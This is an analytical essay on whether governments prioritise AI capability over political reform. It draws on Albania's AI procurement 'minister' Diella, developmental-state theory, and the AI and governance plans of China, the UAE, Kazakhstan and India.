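# When governments rank AI capability above political reform as a development priority

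## Developmental states, political reform, and AI as substitute or complement

Many governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a main route to prosperity and better administration. Some of them do so without changing who governs or giving courts, newspapers and legislatures more power to check those who do. Economists, political scientists and aid donors have often expected political reform to deliver much of what these governments hope to get from AI, such as honest public contracts and sustained economic growth. The question is whether AI can produce these results without political reform or only alongside it.

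Governments do not announce that AI ranks above political reform, so outsiders have to infer the ranking from what a government funds, schedules and measures, in documents such as China's Five-Year Plan, and from what it leaves out. The inference can be wrong, and each case needs its own argument. The same inference can also apply to governments that are not autocracies.

Albania, a parliamentary democracy that hopes to join the European Union by 2030, is a small example of a country using both AI and an independent check against corruption. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software named Diella would become minister for public procurement, the buying of goods and works by the state. Diella had started as a chatbot in January 2025. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its new task as assessing every bid objectively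 to help make Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports Rama's reasoning that software does not take bribes, play favourites or give way to threats. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system, so nobody outside the executive gained power over contracts.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office, SPAK, moved against the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) relays accusations from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 prosecutors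 had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted nobody, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspected that a technology entrepreneur's kidnappers had threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If they are right, even software that scored bids perfectly would have missed the crime, because the tender file would not have shown the threats.

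SPAK was meanwhile pursuing a separate case against the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku. In October 2025 it announced her indictment, alleging that she had manipulated procurement for the €190 million Llogara Tunnel project. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) notes that she was then the highest-ranking sitting official under investigation in the country. Tirana Times reported that SPAK asked parliament to lift her immunity and sought her arrest on the day of the operation against the agency. By November 2026 she had left office and faced trial on corruption and money laundering charges, still unproven, involving €400 million in public contracts. Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026) treats the affair as an instance of political protection and a test of the prosecutors.

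We can't tell from this whether Diella works. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the year after she spoke, so Diella was not yet handling procurement at that point. Around Diella's first anniversary in September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the investigation of its developer. But Albania does have two remedies for corrupt tenders side by side, software under the prime minister's control and a prosecutor who can charge members of the prime minister's cabinet. We need some concepts to work out whether each makes the other more useful or less necessary.

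### Growth led by a strong bureaucracy

East Asia is much of the reason the hope that a government can deliver prosperity first, without changing who holds power, seems credible. A developmental state makes economic catch-up its main aim and uses a capable bureaucracy to steer firms and investment towards it. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the classic account of the idea in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. He argued that nobody could make sense of the speed and form of Japanese growth without the ministry, though he did not claim that it acted alone or always got its way.

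Johnson argued that all states intervene in their economies but for different purposes. A regulatory state, for which his model was the United States, sets the rules of competition and lets the market determine which industries exist. A developmental state decides which industries the country ought to have and then works to create them. He treated Soviet planning as a separate category because state ownership there had become an end in itself, maintained regardless of evidence of waste. In Japan, the economic ministries recruited the best graduates through a highly competitive examination, drafted nearly all legislation and controlled the budget. They also protected the practice of having no political appointees below the minister. Japan held competitive elections throughout its years of fastest growth, but elected politicians left most economic decisions to ministry officials. According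 to the account Johnson cited, independent courts had until recently hardly reviewed these officials at all.

Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) described a stricter developmental state in South Korea. Park Chung-hee's government took control of the commercial banks in 1961 and lent cheaply to the industries it wanted to promote, a practice economists call directed credit. Amsden argued that Korea differed from the many other countries that subsidised industry because it required firms that received cheap loans to meet targets, above all for exports, and withdrew support from those that failed. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) described Taiwan, where firms were smaller and the state relied more on public enterprises, import controls and tax incentives. Wade argued that officials sometimes led the market into industries that private investors would not yet have entered, and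 sometimes only supported what firms were already doing.

Suppose a company wants to build ships in a country that has never exported one. The venture is risky, so private lenders will not lend at a rate the company can afford, and a state bank lends below the market rate instead. The company may be tempted to spend the cheap loan on land or political favours, so the ministry requires it to export a set tonnage by a given year or lose its credit line. The threat is credible only if officials do not sell exemptions, and they are less likely to do so if they are recruited on merit and spend long careers in one ministry. Developmental states had weak domestic checks, but export targets gave them a fairly strict foreign one, because foreign buyers judged the ships for themselves and neither the company nor the ministry could make them buy.

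Peter Evans's *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) compares South Korea with Brazil, India and Zaire, among others, to explain why similar ministries elsewhere had so often failed. Evans argued that a bureaucracy needs both autonomy, meaning enough internal cohesion that businesses cannot buy it, and embeddedness, meaning close enough ties to businesses to learn what they can do. These requirements are in tension, but officials who lack the ties plan in ignorance, and those who have ties without cohesion end up working for the firms they supervise. Evans added that success tends to undo the arrangement, because growth creates large companies and an organised workforce that no longer accept the ministry's guidance.

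Scholars still dispute how much of the growth these institutions explain. Haggard (2018), in *Developmental States*, presents the concept of the developmental state as a challenge to the prevailing approaches in both economics and political science. The World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) attributed more of the growth to schooling, saving and stable prices, and doubted that promoting particular industries had generally worked, though it made a partial exception for directed credit. Selection is also a problem, because the concept arose to account for a handful of fast-growing economies, while plenty of other governments had planning ministries and state banks and ended up with debt rather than successful industries. These objections still leave room for the narrower claim that industrial policy can work where the state is able to say no to the firms it helps.

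Carroll and Jarvis note in *Asia after the Developmental State* that scholars have lately extended the developmental-state explanation to China. The human-rights researcher Nicholas Bequelin does so in *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter. He writes that China broadly followed the path of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, spending heavily on education and infrastructure and providing long-term capital for strategic industries. Deng Xiaoping's view of technology as a "productive force" in its own right gave science a central place in the programme. Bequelin contrasts this with the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that lasting development needs both a strong state and a society able to restrain it, a balance they call the narrow corridor. He finds little such restraint from society in China, yet concludes that the Party-state has so far stayed inside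 the corridor. That conclusion is hard to defend under Acemoglu and Robinson's definition. Either restraint from society matters less than they think, or China is outside the corridor and its development has not yet suffered as a result.

The concept of the developmental state may not fit AI well, because governments also pursue AI for security. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) divides Chinese science policy since 1949 into a military-industrial period, a market-oriented one from 1978 and a security-centred one from 2012, and places AI at the shift from developmental aims to "techno-security statecraft". Other countries mix these motives too. *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0* (Zhang, Hu and Galligan, 2025) summarises a study by Zhenyu Wang of the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, which found that states invested more in AI infrastructure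 where their elites perceived stronger technological rivalry. A government that builds AI out of fear of rivals may keep funding projects that miss their commercial targets, whereas Amsden thought the most important part of the Korean system was withdrawing support from failures.

### What growth did to politics

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset published the best-known argument that prosperity changes politics. Comparing countries in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America, he found that the stable democracies were on average richer, more industrial, more urban and better educated than the rest. He thought the link was causal. In his view, education makes people more tolerant of opponents, a large middle class moderates conflict, and politicians in richer countries accept defeat more readily because they lose less by leaving office. This argument is the core of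 modernisation theory, and it gave governments and donors a reason to pursue growth first and wait for political reform to follow.

South Korea and Taiwan seem to support the idea that economic growth leads to political reform. In South Korea, after a quarter-century of rapid growth under military-backed rule, mass protests in June 1987 forced the government to concede direct presidential elections, which it held that December. Taiwan lifted martial law in the same year, elected a full legislature in 1992 and chose its president by popular vote in 1996. Singapore grew at least as rich without a similar political transition. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and keeps winning regular elections, most recently in May 2025 with 87 of 97 seats. Its leaders base much of their claim to rule on performance legitimacy, which means that people accept a government because it delivers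 results.

Three countries are too few to settle the question, and wider comparisons have narrowed Lipset's thesis. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that wealth strongly protects existing democracies, but that dictatorships did not reliably fall as they grew richer. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that, over a longer period, growth does make a transition to democracy more likely. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, in *From Development to Democracy* (2022), focus instead on rulers' expectations. The governing parties in Taiwan and South Korea conceded elections while they still had good reason to think they could win them, and both won the first direct presidential vote. On this reading, growth made reform less risky for rulers, who still chose whether to pursue it.

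### Reform, capacity and accountability

Political reform changes who holds power or who can check it, through measures such as freer elections, independent courts, a free press, or a legislature that can refuse the executive. Administrative reform changes how well the state carries out its decisions but leaves power where it was. Albania has tried both. The constitutional changes its parliament voted for in 2016 were political reform because they created SPAK, and a prosecutor whom the prime minister does not direct can now indict the prime minister's deputy. Using software to read bids faster and more consistently, under a decree that leaves the prime minister in charge of it, is administrative reform, however good the software is. In doubtful cases, a fair test is whether the change gives anyone new power to refuse or punish the executive.

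State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, from collecting taxes to running clinics. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wang's study divides it into coercive, extractive, delivery and informational capacity. AI affects each of these, through predictive policing, automated tax checks, welfare systems and language models. A tax office gains extractive capacity, for example, by matching millions of invoices and finding the firms that under-report sales. State capacity differs from accountability, which requires officials to answer to a body that can sanction them. If the tax office uses the same invoices to harass an opposition newspaper, a court can hold it accountable by making it stop and pay damages.

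A state can have capacity without accountability, or the reverse, for decades. The Japan that Chalmers Johnson described had a powerful bureaucracy and weak judicial review of it. A country can also have judges willing to rule against the government and a tax office that cannot find half the taxpayers. Governments that buy AI are mostly buying capacity. Whether they also become more accountable depends on who receives the system's output and what that person can do about it.

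### Complements and functional substitutes

Economists classify AI and an institution as complements or substitutes by how the gain from AI changes as the institution improves. If the gain grows, they are complements. If it shrinks, AI is a functional substitute, meaning that it does a job a reformed institution would do, so each adds less where the other is present. Let Y be the outcome of interest, A the level of AI and I the quality of the institution. The cross-effect, ∂²Y/∂A∂I, is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

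Take public money lost to fraud. The state recovers it only if someone detects the fraud and a court then enforces repayment, so

fraud recovered = detection × enforcement × loss.

Suppose a state loses 100 to fraud, and AI raises the share of fraud it detects from 30% to 90%. Where courts enforce 10% of detected cases, recovery rises from 3 to 9, a gain of 6. Where they enforce 70%, it rises from 21 to 63, a gain of 42. AI and courts are therefore complements, since the same software is worth seven times as much in the country with working courts. With enforcement at 10%, even perfect detection would recover only 10, less than the 21 recovered by raising enforcement to 70% without AI.

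If AI monitoring and a free press each independently catch 60% of abuses of office, then AI raises the share caught from zero to 60% where there is no free press. Where there is one, AI catches 60% of the 40% that journalists miss, which raises the share caught by 24 points, from 60% to 84%. AI adds less where the press is free, so the two are substitutes.

| | Courts enforce 10% | Courts enforce 70% | No free press | Free press |
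|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 21 | 0 | 60 |
| With AI | 9 | 63 | 60 | 84 |
| Gain from AI | 6 | 42 | 60 | 24 |

The figures are illustrative, and the fraud result depends more on its assumptions than the press result does. The fraud example assumes that the enforcement rate stays fixed as cases increase. If judges are already at full capacity, extra detection only lengthens the queue, and the gain from AI falls towards zero. If AI produces better evidence as well as more cases, enforcement may rise, and the gain is larger than the formula gives. The press result holds even if AI and journalists tend to find different abuses. If each catches 60 abuses in 100, at least 20 must be caught by both, so AI can add at most 40 to what a free press finds, fewer than the 60 it catches alone.

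AI can be a substitute in this sense and still do little of an institution's work. Software that caught only 5% of abuses would add 5 points to the share caught without a press and 2 points with one. The cross-effect is negative, so the software would count as a functional substitute, but it would be a poor replacement for newspapers. To claim that AI can do an institution's work, one has to show that its effect is large as well as that the cross-effect is negative, and specify which part of the work it does. A newspaper and a monitoring system might both catch a minister taking bribes, but the newspaper prints the story, while the system alerts whoever runs it, who may be the minister.

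### When AI removes the reason to reform

The comparison so far has concerned results for the country, but AI may affect rulers' own interests differently. AI is a political substitute if it removes a ruler's reason to reform, whether or not it does the job of the missing institution. For example, if a system predicts protests well enough for the police to prevent them, a government may avoid concessions it would otherwise have had to make, even though the system recovers no stolen money and exposes no abuse.

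AI can be a complement to political reform in output and a political substitute for it at the same time, as the fraud example shows. Suppose a ruler needs to recover 8 to pay the pensions that keep supporters content, but would rather not have independent courts, which might one day try the ruler's relatives. Without AI, courts that enforce 10% of cases recover only 3, so the ruler accepts the risk and reforms them, which raises enforcement to 70% and recovers 21. With AI, the unreformed courts recover 9, so the ruler can pay the pensions without reform. Yet AI also triples what the country would gain from reform, since raising enforcement from 10% to 70% adds 54 with AI, compared with 18 without it.

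The result assumes that the ruler wants to recover only enough money to pay the pensions. A ruler who wanted to recover as much as possible, and had little to fear from judges, would find reform more attractive after buying AI. If the pensions cost 15, AI alone could not cover them, because even perfect detection brings in only 10 while the courts are weak. The public's demands on the government and the government's fear of an independent court therefore matter as much to the outcome as the quality of the software.

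## How national plans rank AI against political reform

To see whether a national plan puts AI or better institutions first, it helps to look for promises that would embarrass the government if it broke them. Counting approving phrases does not show this, because almost every government says it wants both. Four questions help identify these promises: whether the government sets a numerical target it could miss, whether it makes a named body responsible for delivering by a date, whether it assesses officials on the result, and whether it promises any body outside the executive new power to refuse or punish it.

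The tests on targets, deadlines and assessment apply to political reform as much as to AI. A government could publish the year voters will start electing provincial governors, or the share of senior judges that someone other than the president will choose, and dismiss ministers who hold up either change. If AI has targets, deadlines and career consequences while independent checks have none, it is reasonable to infer that the government puts AI first. This inference is about commitment more than money, because letting a court overrule a minister costs the treasury very little. A large budget for data centres therefore does not mean that a government gave up reform to pay for them.

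### China's 15th Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan has 62 chapters and covers the years to 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* gives the text in English. The plan covers AI mainly in Part Four, on "Digital China", where the government promises to build national clusters of computing centres, support research on new model designs and open up more public data. It also promises to "fully implement" the AI+ initiative, its programme for spreading AI through industry, public services and government.

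None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI directly, and none covers courts or elections. Eight are binding, and these concern schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The other twelve are only expectations. The closest to AI is the share of GDP that comes from the core digital industries, which the planners expect to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The headline indicators are an incomplete guide to the government's priorities, because the targets for AI itself come from the State Council, China's cabinet. In August 2025 it called for uptake of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

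Responsibility is similarly spread out. Part Four of the plan does not put any single ministry in charge of AI+, although in a 2025 document the State Council asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, to coordinate it. Part Eighteen requires every region and department to turn the plan into tasks that superiors can assess.

The passages on government propose using AI to add to state capacity by giving officials more information and helping them act faster. A box on "governance capacity" lists market supervision, workplace safety, disaster relief, public security, the internet and pollution as areas for AI. The planners also want AI to support early warning, command and real-time response in what they call security governance. Another passage proposes using AI on the public tender platform to make projects transparent from start to finish, which is close to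 what Albania wants from Diella. The planners are more cautious about large language models, which departments are to deploy in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", than about many of the industrial uses, which they want to "accelerate". Some local governments had already started, including Shenzhen's Futian district, which announced 70 AI "digital employees" in February 2025.

Part Fourteen, on national security, comes closest to an explicit ranking, putting "political security" at the top of the agenda. The planners define this as the security of state power, the political system and ideology, which in practice means continued rule by the Communist Party. A reform that let voters or judges remove the Party from office would violate that priority, even if it increased growth. This suggests that the government wants AI used widely and has ruled out any political reform that would put its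 own tenure at risk, which is a narrower claim than "AI first".

Milder political change has its own section, Part Sixteen, which covers the rule of law and "whole-process people's democracy". The Party uses this term for a system in which citizens take part through consultation, local self-management and people's congresses, without parties that compete for power. The government promises to improve the congresses' oversight of ministries, courts and prosecutors, and to give the public more ways to comment on draft laws. It will also review the rules that lower authorities issue, and it wants to make court rulings easier to enforce.

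The promise on enforcement could matter a good deal, because AI that detects fraud is more useful where courts enforce repayment. A government can improve enforcement against ordinary debtors and dishonest contractors without letting judges rule against the leadership, so it can get some of the benefit of better courts without political reform.

Oversight by congresses would count as political reform if the congresses could use it against the Party's wishes. But Part Sixteen starts from the "organic unity" of Party leadership, popular rule and law. The Party controls nominations to the National People's Congress, which has never voted down a government bill. Even the government's mid-term evaluation of the plan needs approval from the Party's Central Committee before it goes to the congress's standing committee, as does any amendment to the plan.

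Officials do face checks from inside the Party, and the planners describe the Party's own supervision as the leading form of oversight. These checks can be severe. Discipline bodies punished about 889,000 people in 2024, but they answer to the leadership they would have to restrain. In EUCLERA's translation, the main standard for choosing officials is "political commitment", with a more precise performance assessment to follow. The plan's passage on assessing officials does not mention AI adoption.

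### What the Party proposed in 1987

The Chinese Communist Party has previously been more ambitious about political reform. In September 1986 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, told the head of a Japanese party that China's political structure no longer met the needs of its economic structure. *Deng Xiaoping's Political Programme*, a briefing from the period, quotes his conclusion that without political reform China could not protect the gains of economic reform or be sure of continuing it.

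China pursued political reform partly because the government wanted directors to run the factories. According to Country Studies' *The Third Wave of Reform, Beginning in 1986*, Party cadres had already lost life tenure and were unwilling to give up operational control as well. A manager cannot respond to prices if the Party secretary can reverse every decision, so economic reform depended on moving power away from the secretary. The same history traces the 1987 changes to a 1980 speech in which Deng called for stronger people's congresses, separate Party and government organisations, reform of the cadre system and an independent judiciary.

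The Party took up this agenda at its 13th National Congress, in October 1987. According to People's Daily Online's *"One central task and two basic points" put forward in 1987* (2008), the report by Zhao Ziyang, the Party's leader, contained both a three-stage development strategy running to the mid-21st century and a target for reforming the political system. China Media Project, which studies the vocabulary of Chinese politics, points out that "political reform" headed the report's fifth section. It says the Chinese term refers to how the Party and government lead, and excludes civil service examinations and the drafting of new laws. Yan, who apparently helped draft the report, explained in the People's Daily that one of its central points was to take the Party out of the direct administration of government.

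The 1987 agenda fell far short of liberal democracy. On 13 September 1986, Deng said that China must not imitate the West and warned that too much emphasis on checks and balances could cause problems. He valued the existing system for its quick decisions. Separating the Party from the government would have freed ministries and managers from Party committees without giving citizens a way to remove the Party. It would still have passed the test on independent checks more convincingly than anything in the 2026 plan, because a ministry no longer under a Party committee's daily direction could have refused some of its instructions.

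Zhao lost his post after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. China Media Project found that his successor, Jiang Zemin, left the central phrase of Zhao's programme, "separation of the party and the government", out of all three of his congress reports. Jiang's 2002 report, which China Daily's *党的十六大报告全文(中英对照)* (2013) reproduces, still had a section on "Political Development and Restructuring", subject to principles that include Party leadership. Political restructuring was in a section title again in 2012, but not in 2017 or 2022. The 2026 planners commit themselves to Party leadership in every area and at every stage of economic and social development, which is close to the opposite of what Zhao proposed.

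### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies without political parties. Its government does far better than China's on the tests of targets, deadlines and assessment. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. In the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he describes AI as an "executive partner" that can act without human intervention and evaluate its own results.

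Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce responsible for delivering this, and a vice-president oversees him. Throughout the two-year programme, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools, which ties careers to AI more directly than most governments have.

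The assessment is a weaker discipline than South Korea's export targets were, because no outsider judges the result. The cabinet both sets the target and decides whether agencies have met it. A director general who quickly installs a poor system may score better than one who tests a system for a year and rejects it. It is also unclear what "half" means, since sectors, services and operations are different units. The announcement doesn't give a count of any of them, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring progress.

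So far the government has mostly reported preparation. In May 2026 Al Gergawi's team was still identifying what the change would require, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that opened the programme's strategy track, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The track has seven pillars, including policy, foresight and government performance.

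The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, together with FedAI, a shared platform through which agencies can obtain models and software. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 companies and organisations have joined FedAI and lists the strategy's targets. The government will train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time operations take by at least half, and keep at least 90% of its AI agents on secure government infrastructure. It also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%. This last target needs a definition, because an office that decides 80% of cases correctly cannot become 90% more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90% and decide 98% correctly. The 24-month programme is seven months old, and none of these reports gives the share of operations that agents now run.

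An earlier project brought AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that links federal and local laws to court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system tracks how laws work in practice and proposes changes to them. Sheikh Mohammed said it would speed up the drafting of laws by as much as 70%. Unlike legislatures in many countries, the UAE's Federal National Council cannot block a bill. It debates bills and can propose amendments, but the rulers can enact a law over its objections. The electorate for half of the council's 40 seats grew from fewer than 7,000 people in 2006 to almost 400,000 in 2023, but the council's powers have remained advisory. The executive therefore has to catch any flaws in AI-assisted drafts itself, while its leaders have asked for faster drafting.

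### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government pursued political change alongside AI, starting a national AI programme and replacing the constitution within about a year. Both efforts began with President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's annual address of 8 September 2025, on Kazakhstan "in the era of artificial intelligence". He announced a ministry for AI, gave the country three years to become fully digital, and proposed replacing the two-chamber parliament with a single chamber.

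Tokayev turned the AI half of the speech into a decree on 9 June 2026. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Указ Президента Республики Казахстан* (2026) prints it with the strategy it approves, "Digital Qazaqstan", which promises the "total" adoption of AI by 2029. The decree gives the government three months to write an action plan, makes the head of each state body personally responsible for reaching the strategy's key indicators, and puts the Presidential Administration, the president's office, in charge of enforcement. The strategy covers the economy, the state apparatus and services for citizens, and names the United States, Singapore, South Korea and Estonia as models. Kazakhstan therefore does about as well as the UAE on targets, deadlines and assessment, and the officials responsible all answer to the president.

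Tokayev had suggested a referendum on constitutional reform in 2027, but voters approved an entirely new constitution in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It abolished the Senate and created a single chamber, the Kurultai, whose 145 members win their seats through party lists. It also created a vice-president, whom the president appoints with the Kurultai's consent. The vice-president takes over if the president leaves office early, as the chair of the Senate did before.

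On balance, the changes strengthened the presidency. Tokayev can choose his own stand-in, the vice-president. The Kurultai can refuse his choice, which would be a serious check if it had a strong opposition. But party lists replace the single-member districts that filled 29 of the 98 lower-house seats in 2023 and allowed independents to stand, and only parties registered by the Ministry of Justice can enter parliament. Losing the Senate probably mattered less, since the president appointed some of its members and loyal local assemblies chose most of the others. The constitution keeps the limit of one seven-year presidential term, adopted in 2022, which will be a real constraint if Tokayev leaves office in 2029.

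Tokayev now treats political reform as largely complete. *Опубликован полный текст Послания Президента народу Казахстана* (Брынюк, 2026) contains his address of 28 October 2026 to the Kurultai. Tokayev praised the constitution for renewing the country's political architecture, said he saw no need to dwell on the subject, and turned to the economy. He also said discipline and order must come first in society.

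*Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Digital Economy, Technology Push Across Industry* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the achievements President Tokayev listed were mainly infrastructure: two supercomputers running, a third due by the end of the year, and a fibre-optic cable being laid across the Caspian Sea. But he conceded that Kazakhstan still had to show results. He said agencies sometimes only automated existing procedures, or bought expensive software without a clear idea of how they would use it. Officials are likely to behave this way when their superiors measure adoption, and the same could happen in the UAE.

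A month later, at an AI conference in Moscow, Tokayev said that the adoption of AI had been "declared a priority in the programme of our reforms". Prime's *Токаев назвал цифровизацию приоритетом в программе реформ Казахстана* (2026) also reports his remark that the new constitution makes science and innovation a strategic direction for the state. This is the closest any of these leaders has come to stating a ranking, but he was speaking to AI specialists and did not compare AI with courts or elections. "Reform" here includes buying computers, so a government can carry out much of it without giving anyone new power to refuse the executive.

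### India

An elected government can produce a similar plan. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion). The mission aims to give companies and researchers shared access to at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. A unit under the electronics ministry runs it. The cabinet's announcement set no AI score for ministers or civil servants, so by that measure India's commitment was weaker than the UAE's or Kazakhstan's. One of the mission's seven pillars, "Safe and Trusted AI", funds tools and guidelines for responsible use, but it creates no body outside the government that can punish an agency for misusing AI.

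The IndiaAI Mission did not need to create checks on the Indian government because other institutions already have power over it. In February 2024 the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that had let donors fund parties anonymously, with most of the money going to the governing party. In the general election that ended in June 2024, that party lost its majority and had to govern in coalition.

The ranking can also occur in a democracy. India's 2023 data protection law allows the central government to exempt its own agencies from most of the law's duties on grounds such as security and public order. The law also amended the Right to Information Act, which citizens and journalists use to obtain official records. The amendment removed a clause that let officials release personal information when a larger public interest justified it, though a more general public-interest override survives. The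 government brought the amendment into force in November 2025. People need laws like these to find out how an agency used an algorithm against a particular person, and the changes gave the executive more power while the state was expanding its use of AI.

| | China | UAE | Kazakhstan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets for AI | None among the 20 headline indicators; uptake targets in a separate 2025 document | Half of sectors, services and operations | Key indicators for services, the economy and the state | At least 10,000 processors |
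| Responsible body and deadline | Planning agency coordinates; 2027 and 2030 | Taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs; April 2028 | Head of each state body; 2029 | Unit under the electronics ministry; five years |
| What officials are assessed on | Political commitment first, then performance | Speed and skill in adopting AI | Reaching the strategy's indicators | No AI score announced |
| New independent checks | More oversight by congresses, under Party leadership | None announced | None in the AI decree; the new constitution strengthens the president | None in the AI mission |

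The case that a government ranks AI above political reform is strongest for the UAE, which has tied careers to AI while keeping its national council advisory. For Kazakhstan, the case depends on reading the new constitution as a gain for the president, which a defender of the Kurultai's new powers could dispute. China's leaders put political security above both AI and political reform. India's AI mission alone does not support the case, which rests on what the government has done to the right to information.

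### Whether a development plan is the right place to look

These may be the wrong documents in which to look for political reform, since nobody expects a programme for faster permits to include a redesign of the legislature. Neither India's AI mission nor the UAE's programme mentions independent checks, yet Indian voters can remove their government and Emirati voters cannot. The omission of such checks from a plan is therefore weak evidence unless one also knows which checks exist outside it.

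The objection does not work well for China, because the Five-Year Plan already covers politics. It has chapters on people's congresses, courts, religion, the armed forces and Party discipline, so the government had a place to address political reform and chose what to put there. Zhao's speech was a Party congress report, a different kind of document from the plan, so it is fairer to compare it with later congress reports. Political restructuring has disappeared from their section titles too.

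The UAE's April announcement concerns how ministries work, and taken alone it is no evidence of what the rulers think about elections. The main evidence of their views is that over two decades they widened the vote for the Federal National Council without giving it the power to stop a law. Kazakhstan put its political changes in a separate document, so the decree and the constitution have to be read together.

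Independent checks on the AI itself, however, do belong in an AI programme. A government could let an auditor outside the cabinet suspend a system that keeps making unlawful decisions, or give citizens the right to have a judge review a refusal issued by software. Neither would require electoral reform. China's planners promise stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments and rules on who is liable for harm, but they leave these to the executive's own regulators. The UAE promises "continuous performance and impact assessment" as agencies adopt AI agents, but its announcement names no assessor outside the government.

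## The case for building AI capability before political reform

A government that sets deadlines for AI and none for independent checks may have good reasons for that order. None of the governments of China, the UAE, Kazakhstan and India has published a full argument for it, but one can assemble the argument from the work of a Chinese reformer of the late Qing dynasty, several American political scientists and a scholar of Chinese technology law. The version most favourable to these governments has seven premises:

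1. A country's strength depends more on its technology than on its philosophy or constitution. Kang Youwei held this, and so, with reservations, did Deng Xiaoping.
2. AI is becoming the technology that matters most, and countries that delay will fall behind their rivals. Xi Jinping takes this view, as do Americans who want to keep advanced chips from China.
3. Giving people a larger say in politics before the state has strong institutions leads to disorder. Samuel Huntington argued this, and Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder make a similar claim about elections.
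4. Governments that face few outside checks can develop and spread AI faster. Angela Huyue Zhang argues this about China and the UAE, at least for the short term.
5. People accept a government that gives them good clinics, quick permits and safe streets, and AI can improve these sooner than constitutional change can. Singapore's leaders have long relied on the first half of this, and the UAE's leaders are acting on the second.
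6. A government that postpones political reform can still carry it out later, from a stronger position. Fareed Zakaria has defended this order for many authoritarian countries.
7. The gains from moving quickly outweigh the harm that unchecked officials do in the meantime. Any government that chooses this order for the public's benefit has to believe this, though few say so.

If all seven claims are true, a government should build AI capability first and reform later. Nobody named here defends the whole argument. Huntington wrote in 1968, and Zhang describes an advantage without recommending that other countries copy it.

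### Material strength

Kang Youwei watched the Qing court fail to stop European powers and then Japan from carving up China. In 1898 he took part in the Hundred Days' Reform, which tried to remake the state but ended when the Empress Dowager Cixi staged a palace coup and put a bounty on him. Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter that travels in Asia, Europe and the United States convinced Kang that a country's strength rested on material power alone. Europe's lead over China, Kang wrote, "has nothing to do with philosophy". He proposed sending students to more advanced countries and having them apply what they learned to industry, infrastructure and the armed forces, above all the navy. He expected this to modernise China without the social chaos that opponents of reform predicted.

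The navy fits Kang's theory poorly. Qing officials had been buying foreign ships and building arsenals since the 1860s, and by 1894 their northern fleet had two German-built battleships heavier than anything Japan owned. Japan still defeated that fleet within months, partly because of divided command and corruption, which better ships could not have fixed. Kang also campaigned for a constitutional monarchy, so his views support the importance of technology but give little support for leaving the constitution unchanged.

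Bequelin finds the same prescription in Deng, who treated science and technology as the driver of his other three Modernisations (agriculture, industry and defence). But Deng, too, said in 1986 that China could not protect its economic gains without political reform.

Rivalry with the United States made the argument more urgent. The 1991 Gulf War showed Chinese commanders that their forces were decades behind, and the leadership ordered them to prepare for high-technology regional wars. In 2001 an American spy plane made a forced landing on Hainan Island, and its contents revealed how thoroughly the United States could exploit other countries' signals. In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the global reach of American surveillance. Bequelin credits these episodes with speeding up China's push for technological autonomy, including its BeiDou satellite navigation system.

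In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China to slow its progress in AI. The American AI company Anthropic calls for tighter controls and warns that authoritarian governments could otherwise set the norms for AI. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Xi told officials in January 2026 that China was close to an "epoch-making" technological revolution and compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

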